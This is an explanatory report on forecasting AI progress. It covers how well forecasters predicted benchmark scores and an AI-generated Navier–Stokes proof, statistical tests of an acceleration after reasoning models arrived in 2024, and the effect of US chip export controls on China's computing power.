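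A straight line in log-odds would also have been an unreliable forecast. A line through the scores of June 2024 and April 2025 gives about 74% for the end of 2025, when the record was 41%. The first score was also uncertain, since 1% of a few hundred problems is only a handful of correct answers. The line was less accurate than the experts over the first six months but much more accurate over the following nine.

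Using a broader index can make a trend line more reliable. Around the start of 2026, one forecaster extended the ECI trend by a year, to 169, and converted this into a FrontierMath score of about 85%. The forecaster expected a slightly lower score, perhaps 80%, which was still too low but much closer than earlier forecasts made in percentage points.

#### Halfway between two trends

Todd also says he misjudged the pace of progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the earlier rate. His forecasts were often halfway between the two trends and gave too little weight to further acceleration, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

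The halfway point is a reasonable choice for someone who must name one number and wants to avoid large errors. The trouble comes from putting a narrow interval around it. Suppose the ECI will rise by either 6 or 14 points a year, with equal probability, and that scores scatter around either trend with a standard deviation of 4 points. After two years the gain should be near 12 or near 28. The midpoint is 20. If the faster trend holds and the gain is 28, three forecasters would have given that outcome the following probabilities, for an interval one point wide:

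| Forecast | Probability near 28 | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 20, standard deviation 4 | 1.3% | −4.3 |
| Bell curve around 20, widened to 8.9 | 3.0% | −3.5 |
| Half on each trend | 5.0% | −3.0 |

The widened curve has the same mean and variance as the mixture and recovers more than half of the loss. The mixture does better because it puts less probability on the middle. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

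Together, the LEAP experts' forecasts covered some of the uncertainty that the typical expert's forecast missed. A bell curve fitted in log-odds to their typical percentiles for the end of 2027 gives about a 0.5% chance of a result of 94% or more. Adding the disagreement between the experts' medians raises this to about 3% and improves the log score from −5.3 to −3.6. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation across all LEAP's questions, so a user who reads only the typical expert's interval misses about half of the uncertainty.

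The most accurate forecast came from people who already expected fast progress. The AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, mostly followers and newsletter readers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%; the result was 40.7%. Half of the respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unlikely to assume that progress would return to its old pace. But respondents who expected this by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected it later.

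### A famous open problem

A proof either exists or doesn't, unlike a benchmark score, which can rise gradually. The best-known targets are the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025.

AI researchers expected that AI would not achieve the next result for decades. AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered the December 2024 survey. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd.

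In August and September 2025, LEAP asked a slightly easier question that also counted substantial assistance from AI. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. This was about 28 years earlier than the researchers' median forecast. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

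Even forecasts from earlier the same year were too slow. In June 2026, 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. Their question is stricter, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Publication can take years, but that hardly explains a median nine years away. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten forecasts its author made in January, including one that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, as AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, its author judged that this forecast had failed, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

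#### A rate that stood still

These forecasts did give an early solution some probability. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the researchers' median of 2054 implies a rate of about 2.3% a year and a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. The log scores for 4%, Todd's 7% and LEAP's 10% are −3.2, −2.7 and −2.3. None of these scores is terrible, and one event cannot show that 10% was wrong.

The median forecasts of the LEAP experts were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Human mathematicians had solved one of the problems in 25 years, which is a hazard rate of 0.04 a year. Starting from September 2025, that rate gives 9%, 19% and 46% for the same dates. The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 are therefore almost the same as a forecast that assumes the human rate will continue. The match may be a coincidence, but many of those with low forecasts did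 cite this history.

Those with high forecasts argued that AI made the old rate irrelevant. They often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The panel's report later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A different company produced the proof 20 months after the statement. One expert on the other side quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

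People mainly disagreed about whether skill at problems with known answers would carry over to research. When AI won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), sceptics replied that IMO problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving FrontierMath problems and producing original ideas.

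A conditional forecast could have included both views. Suppose a forecaster in September 2025 gave a 15% chance to FrontierMath passing 80% within a year, and put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 40% if that happened and 5% if it didn't. The overall probability would have been about 10%, the same as the experts' median. But as soon as FrontierMath passed 80%, the forecast would have risen to 40%, before AI had solved any famous problem.

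Even a steady rise in underlying ability can produce hundreds of solved problems in one year, because problems of similar difficulty come within reach at about the same time. AI Impacts found this threshold effect in transatlantic flight. A hazard rate that rises with measured ability would allow for such clusters of proofs, while a constant rate would miss them.

### Who came closest

In Todd's October 2026 scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what these leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

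Results outside mathematics also support the ranking. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above every group's average forecast, but the record was already 53% a year earlier.

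Steinhardt found a similar order in 2023, with the Metaculus crowd and himself first, then AI experts, then superforecasters. On mathematics, though, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath. Only the public differed much, with a forecast for 2030 that was 25 points lower than the experts'.

The misses are also not fully independent. Faster progress in general would raise mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue together, so all five low forecasts may come from one underestimate of the pace of progress. And any group that always expects fast progress will look best over a fast 18 months, so the forecast scores are better evidence of who was right about this period than of who forecasts well.

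### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters also overestimate AI progress, often enough to rule out a simple bias toward underestimating it. Steinhardt's 2021 contestants expected 70.4% on a test of image recognition under deliberate attack, and the result was 66.6%. A 2023 analysis published by Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 review of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

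Public figures have made bolder errors. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026 and graded four as missed. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The one correct forecast was of a gold medal at the 2025 IMO. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Two of the four misses, on radiologists and agents, were about how quickly AI would change people's work, which depends on much more than what AI can do.

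The AI Digest respondents were right about FrontierMath but overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The record was 72% soon after the survey opened, and they expected it to reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 80.9%. Some had reasoned that benchmarks climb quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. That argument worked for FrontierMath, but at 72%, SWE-bench Verified was already past the steepest part. Faulty questions may also put the ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems contain errors, and found that the models it had tested had together solved only 87%. A forecaster who uses log-odds should therefore estimate the highest achievable score first and measure progress towards that.

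AI Impacts' surveys have a mixed record. The 2024 forecast that a famous proof was three decades away came from the fourth round, but the first round held up well. In that round, in 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT had surprised the press, and judged their timing "just right" overall.

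## Reasoning models and the faster trend after 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. In the eighteen months since GPT-4, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen only 3.8 points, to 130.0. o1-mini raised it by 6.6 points in one day, to 136.6.

Developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models also used more computation to reason at length before each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) treats these changes together because they arrived within a few months of each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the faster trend.

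METR's time horizon rose less abruptly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024, had a time horizon of 19 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also non-reasoning, reached 30 minutes in October, and the full o1 reached 39 minutes in December.

### Two doubling times

In March 2025, METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which tested 13 models on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on the same kinds of task. The paper reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". The doubling time from 2024 onward was closer to four months.

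"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" expresses little confidence in the faster rate because it rested on only seven frontier models. When the very short tasks were left out, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate, which is evidence against a faster trend. The paper says that agent training and the automation of AI research could speed up the trend, and that slower growth in computing power could slow it down.

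Long-range forecasts depended heavily on which of the two rates was used. Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. The long-run trend gave mid-2029, and the faster one gave roughly 2027. They published both dates but did not assign a probability to either trend.

A forecaster could have assigned probabilities to the slow and fast trends and updated them as new models were released. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 56 minutes. Nine months later, the horizon would be 137 minutes on the slow trend and 266 minutes on the fast one. Suppose the forecaster started with even odds and expected records to scatter around either trend by about half a doubling. On 19 November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reached 162 minutes. Updating on that record would have lowered the probability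 of the fast trend from 50% to 28%. Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 289 minutes. Updating on that record instead would have raised the probability from 50% to 91%.

A swing this large within a week means the forecaster has left something out. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model well. Including this measurement error lowers the 91% to about 63%. The question could not be settled from the time horizon alone in 2025, when Todd was placing forecasts halfway between the two trends.

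### One bend in the line

The simplest statistical test compares how well a straight line and a line with one bend fit the record. Epoch AI ran this test on ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025, which covered 149 models and 17 frontier data points. The analysts tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, each time fitting two straight segments that met at that date. The best fit had the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

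A line with a bend always fits at least as well as one without, so the analysts used two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. On one score, the difference corresponds to odds of about 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend, or a probability of 85% for someone who began with even odds. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because searching through 5,000 dates gives the bent line more freedom than the penalty accounts for. When the analysts resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better on the stricter score about 80% of the time.

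The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The same kind of analysis, applied to METR's time horizon, found that progress became 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, also dates the acceleration to about April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times.

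The estimated date of April 2024 is surprisingly early if reasoning models caused the change, since the first ones came out that September. The 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before their release. The fitting method may explain the early date. It uses two line segments that have to meet, so if o1 brought both a sudden jump and a faster pace, the fit can only approximate the jump by placing the bend too early.

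### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a harder test, which checked how well different curves predict data they were not fitted to. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

The analysts compared eight curves. One was a single straight line. Another was a pair of lines that did not have to meet, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third was a line with at most one bend, at a date the software chose. The other five accelerated continuously, and ranged from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

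The procedure imitates a forecaster who refits a curve after every release:

1. Take only the data up to a starting date, which was June 2024 for the ECI, and fit all eight curves.
2. Use each curve to predict the scores of the following six months, and calculate the typical size of its errors.
3. Add the next data point, refit the curves, and predict again.
4. Continue to the end of the data, then rank the curves by their average error.

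The analysts had chosen six months in advance as the main test period. They removed individual data points, or blocks of days, to see whether the ranking changed. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because labs have begun to release models more often. If every release counts equally, a busy period gets more weight, and more frequent records can look like faster progress. One version therefore filled in a value for every day between records. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

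For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

The two lines had an advantage over the other curves because the analysts labeled which models were reasoning models, knowing by 2026 that the distinction mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to and would have had to guess both the jump and the new pace. The result is good evidence about the shape of the change, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change by fitting curves.

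Several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test could not establish a precise growth rate. This matters a lot for long-range forecasts, because two straight lines imply that progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been steady since, while an accelerating curve implies that it is still speeding up. ECI data from the following months slightly favour steady progress. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was half a point above a straight line through the reasoning models' records. By mid-August no model in the data had beaten it, so the record had fallen 2 points below the line.

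### Why the estimates differ

That line comes from a later analysis by Epoch AI, which produced the familiar rates of 6 and 14 points a year. The single-bend fit gave 8 and 15 points a year.

The later analysis gives a lower estimate of the slow pace mainly because it starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. The single-bend fit also included models from 2021 and 2022, when the record score was climbing quickly. The record rose from about 109 in December 2021 to 119 with GPT-3.5 three months later, and to 126 with GPT-4.

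The fast pace is lower than in the single-bend fit because the two lines don't have to meet. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the ordinary one, and the single-bend fit has to make up this difference with a steeper slope. If the two lines are extended backwards, they cross in February 2024, so a method that forces them to meet should put the bend well before September.

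The full o1 model scored 8.4 points above the ordinary line in December 2024. Fitting a separate line to reasoning models divides that difference into about 4.7 points from the jump, 2.0 from three months at the faster pace, and 1.7 from ordinary scatter. By June 2026 the reasoning line was 18 points above where the ordinary line would have been, and the faster pace accounted for three quarters of that gap.

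A jump process would therefore have allowed for o1 but missed most of the faster trend that followed. A switching model like the one in the worked example would have handled that trend better but missed the initial jump. The best model for this case is a switching model that also jumps in level whenever its state changes. Grace noticed the same pattern in older technologies, where changes of pace often coincided with jumps.

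#### Ordinary models sped up too

The bend may also have an early date because ordinary models began improving faster more than six months before o1-preview. Their record score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. The slow pace of 6 points a year is thus an average of one flat year and one fast year.

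| Data and method | Slow pace | Fast pace | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bend, from December 2021 | 8 | 15 | None allowed |
| Separate lines, from GPT-4 | 6 | 14 | 4.7 |
| Separate lines, with ordinary models measured from Claude 3 Opus | 11 | 14 | 4.8 |

The last row is rough because it uses only the first and last ordinary models of that year. The jump is about 5 points wherever the ordinary line starts, but the speed-up is fragile. It falls from 2.3 times to 1.3 times if the flat year after GPT-4 was an exception.

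The flat year was probably an exception to some degree, because GPT-4 had been a large leap. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and if its true score was lower, there was more progress in the flat year. On the other hand, one fast year is a poor guide to the earlier pace, and the longer record gives about 8 points a year. Forecasts of what would happen if the effect of reasoning models faded should therefore consider a range of perhaps 6 to 11 points a year, rather than treat 6 as known.

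### How soon could anyone have known?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used artificial data to measure how long it takes to detect an acceleration. The researchers repeatedly fitted a line with one bend to the best models so far, and counted the acceleration as detected once the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, they detected a doubling of pace within two to three months.

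In the example settings, developers release 600 models over ten years, and there are 30 benchmarks. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores below 5% or above 95% because they carry little information. Models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, equivalent to about one month of progress or 1.2 ECI points.

The simulation resembles the paper's real data in some respects. Both have about 60 models a year, and the real data average 7.4 scores per model, compared with 7.5 in the simulation. The simulated noise is also realistic for recent years, since it matches the scatter of the record-setting reasoning models around their trend line, about 1.2 points. Ordinary models scattered more, by about 2.0 points, which would have made a change in 2024 harder to see.

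The simulation assumes far more useful models than there are in reality. Every simulated model follows the frontier trend, apart from noise. Most real releases are small, cheap or behind the frontier, and only 13 reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. Detection takes longer if only a quarter of the simulated models speed up. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration might be gradual, while the simulated one happens all at once.

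The method detects changes quickly but also raises many false alarms. In artificial data without any acceleration, it reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If the chance of a real change of pace within a year is 26%, as in the worked example, and the method never misses one, an alarm raises that probability only to 48%. The researchers therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further, not as proof.

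The real data did not trigger the alarm, because the estimated speed-up in 2024 was 1.95 times and the threshold was 2. Analysts who looked at the evidence directly took longer to identify the speed-up than the simulation suggests. Six months after o1-preview's release, METR wrote that the trend "may have accelerated". Epoch AI fitted a trend with a single bend to data that ended 15 months after the release.

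Waiting for a test to cross a threshold is therefore a poor policy. After fifteen months, a forecast that corrected for the jump but kept the old pace would have been 10 points too low. A forecaster can avoid the wait by keeping both paces in the forecast and updating the weight on each, as in the worked example.

### Will the curve level off?

All of Epoch AI's curves keep rising, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data are equally compatible with a plateau. They present this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

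They first fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. They estimated that its *turning point*, after which growth slows towards a ceiling, had already passed on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve, but found a turning point far in the future.

Their second model treats ability as a product of two technologies:

time horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

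Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning curve applies only to models trained to reason. The inflection points, after which growth slows, are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This suggests that gains from ordinary training were starting to slow in late 2024 and that reasoning kept overall progress going. It also suggests that gains from reasoning will level off, and that progress will then stop unless something new replaces them.

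A series of S-curves looks exponential because the curves are multiplied together. If two technologies are far below their ceilings and each grows by 50% a year, their product grows by 125% a year. Once the first reaches its ceiling, the product grows by 50% a year, and once both have, it stops growing. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points.

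On a logarithmic scale, however, growth in that general version only slows down, so it doesn't produce the upward bend that Epoch AI found in 2024. The fitted model can produce one, because the contribution from reasoning starts when the first reasoning models appear. It resembles the switching model with an added jump, except that the fast state fades on its own.

#### The evidence for a plateau

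The single S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. These errors are in squared minutes, so the most recent models, which have the longest time horizons, dominate the average. Missing a 160-minute time horizon by a quarter gives a squared error of 1,600, while predicting 10 minutes for a 5-minute horizon gives only 25. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons, so equal percentage errors counted equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they scored all the curves on the data used to fit them.

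These errors are weak evidence about the shape of progress. Replacing the two S-curves in the product model with exponentials gives an average squared error of 2,875, compared with 340 for METR's curve. The exponential version could have matched METR's score, because it can reproduce a curve like METR's almost exactly by giving reasoning nearly no weight. It did far worse because the researchers fitted it to success on individual tasks and then scored it on time horizons.

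#### What happened next

Later measurements are a better test of the S-curve, which reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. If the turning point was in June 2025, when the best time horizon was around 100 minutes, the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded this with 289 minutes in November 2025, five days after the last model in the data. Its uncertainty interval was wide enough to include 200 minutes, so this result alone would not refute the curve.

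By April 2026, the time horizon at 80% reliability had reached three hours. Kwa and colleagues had found that time horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that ratio still held, the 50% time horizon was about 15 hours, more than four times the ceiling.

The product model's forecast was also too low. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and a seven-month doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes gives about four and a half hours for April 2026, less than a third of the estimated 15 hours.

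Testing its central prediction, a slowdown after June 2026, requires data from after that date. There was no new ECI record between June and mid-August, but two-month gaps between records are normal. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 and the many mathematical results that followed are hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in June.

The argument does not depend on those dates. If each method of improving AI eventually runs out, steady growth requires a steady supply of new methods. Extending the trend assumes that this supply will continue, and fitting a curve to past scores cannot test that assumption. The disagreement is about how often breakthroughs occur (their hazard rate) and how long each one lasts. It has large consequences for forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends its own trend to October 2028 and projects a time horizon of 17 weeks.

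### Could both measures share a flaw?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both accelerated in 2024, but critics doubt that their errors are independent, so the agreement between them may be weaker evidence than it seems. Both rely mainly on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because it needs a quick way to tell whether an answer is correct. Both measures could therefore accelerate in the same year even if AI improved much less at everything else.

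A linear formula that converts ECI scores into the logarithm of time horizons explains 85% of the variation. This close match does not answer the question, because any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will match fairly well, whether or not their trends change slope at the same time for the same reason.

Another version of the objection is that the ECI's units depend on a statistical model, and different units could stretch or compress part of the curve. The researchers suspect, for example, that they overestimate how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models have scored well on them yet.

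This second version has good replies. METR measures difficulty by how long people take, and calculates each model's time horizon separately, so a fault in the ECI's scale cannot affect its results. METR's own scale has problems, but the known one would make recent progress look slower than it was. Kwa and colleagues suspected that they had underestimated how long people need for the longest tasks. Epoch AI also built an index from WeirdML with a similar statistical model and got a straight line, so the method does not automatically create a bend.

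The concern about the type of task is harder to dismiss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether developers had improved mainly on the benchmarks they advertise. It compared 9 recent benchmarks for which at least one leading lab had published results with 10 for which none had. Models appeared better on the advertised benchmarks by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave a difference as large, so it may be due to chance.

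The comparison is reassuring about deliberate tuning for particular tests, but it doesn't rule out a shared flaw. It measured the size of the gap, not whether the gap grew after 2024. Training a model on mathematics and programming will also improve its scores on tests in those fields that the lab never mentions.

Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Because the study ended in early 2025, it included few reasoning models and provides little evidence about the faster trend.

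The lack of acceleration on WeirdML is the only direct sign that the speed-up might be limited. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on these conditions in training, which Epoch AI suggests is one reason for the result. It also points out that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily have gone unnoticed.

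A distorted benchmark scale cannot explain AI's proofs of open problems in 2026, but a computer can check many of those proofs, so they are still the kind of task that favours AI. Forecasters have strong reasons to use the faster pace for mathematics and programming. The older pace deserves considerably more weight for work whose quality is slow or difficult to judge, because nobody has measured a comparable change there.

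## Export controls and cuts in computing power

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow China's progress in AI. Each rule took effect on a particular day, but its impact on Chinese AI models depended on how many chips Chinese companies already had, what other chips they could buy or rent, and how well they used them.

### Four years of rules

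The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the controls. The table follows the chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) up to September 2025, and relies mostly on the bureau's notices after that.

| Date | Rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips need a licence | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
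| October 2023 | The A800 and H800 need one too | Nvidia sells the H20, with much less arithmetic power |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Memory limits how many AI chips China can make |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing in three tiers | A new administration drops enforcement in May |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | The bureau approves H20 sales in August, but Chinese officials discourage purchases |
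| January 2026 | Applications to sell the H200 get case-by-case review | By late November, Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Nvidia pauses shipments to four South-East Asian countries |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls in January 2026. Officials no longer start from a presumption of denial when a company applies to sell the H200 or a similar chip to China. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. The government also takes 25% through an import tariff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor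 Chips* (2026), the legality of this arrangement is doubtful.

The November 2026 rule tightened export controls again. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the requirements. A data centre needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so much of the effect will come in 2027 at the earliest.

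Some rules never take full effect. The US government did not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule after May 2025 and formally removed most of it in November 2026. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change within weeks. The suspension lasts until 10 January 2027 under the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

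Other announcements restate existing rules. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an overview by the investor Wing, described this as closing a loophole. But *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the requirement dates from November 2023. The guidance was a news shock for anyone who had thought such sales were legal.

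Export rules have changed roughly twice a year, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening, so a three-year forecast that holds today's rules fixed relies on an assumption that will probably prove false. A regime-switching model suits this record better. It has a strict state and a permissive state, with a substantial chance of moving from either to the other.

### Where China's computing power comes from

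In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk added up the chips available to Chinese companies by every route. It counted them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
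| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

A colleague separately estimated the total from the amount of computation that Chinese models need and got nearly the same result. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

A rule that closes one route to computing power leaves the others open. It also applies only to new purchases, so the chips already in China keep running. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in its May guidance that legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had. Forecasters should therefore model the stock of chips as growing more slowly or not at all, rather than disappearing.

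#### Redesigned chips and stockpiles

Chinese customers' legal chip purchases rose after the first rule. In the two years before it, they bought A100s equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. In the year after it, they bought A800s and H800s equivalent to 155,000 H100s. After the 2023 rule, they bought H20s equivalent to another 224,000 H100s in about a year and a half.

These purchases would probably have been much larger without the controls, because demand for AI chips grew enormously everywhere. China's share of the world's supply is therefore more informative than the size of its purchases. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI puts that share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and finds that it had fallen over time.

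Measuring chips in H100-equivalents also misses part of the 2023 rule's effect. An H20 has only about 15% of an H200's arithmetic power, but it moves data to and from memory very quickly, so it is much better for running finished models than for training new ones. The rule may therefore have slowed AI training in China more than AI services.

Buyers can often prepare for an export control before it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security takes time to write its rules, which gives companies warning, and sometimes lets sales continue for a while afterwards. In 2020, Chinese regulators also made Nvidia agree to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics chips, and a company with that much stock would not run short as soon as a ban began.

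#### Smuggling and renting

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and about as many as the American lab xAI had at the time.

One news story can change such an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly planned to divert Nvidia chips worth $2.6 billion to Chinese buyers. The number of chips in China had not changed, so this 30% rise was a news shock. Similar stories have followed. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Bloomberg reported in late November 2026 that at least two Chinese data centres had Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which the US had not approved for export to China.

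Rented capacity is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents, depending mainly on how much of the capacity not used by American labs goes to Chinese customers. The upper end is more than three times ChinaTalk's total for all routes, so nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power the November 2026 rule could remove.

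#### Chinese chips

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Huawei's production has since grown, but Nvidia's has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that could fall to around 1% by 2028.

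CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues the opposite, that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals and have sped up China's drive to supply itself. Both can be true, because a ban can make a country build up its own chip industry faster and still leave it further behind in total computing power for several years. A forecast for 2028 depends mostly on the shortfall in computing power, while one for 2035 may depend more on the faster growth of the domestic industry.

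### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. According to Wing, investors feared that cheap Chinese models would reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day.

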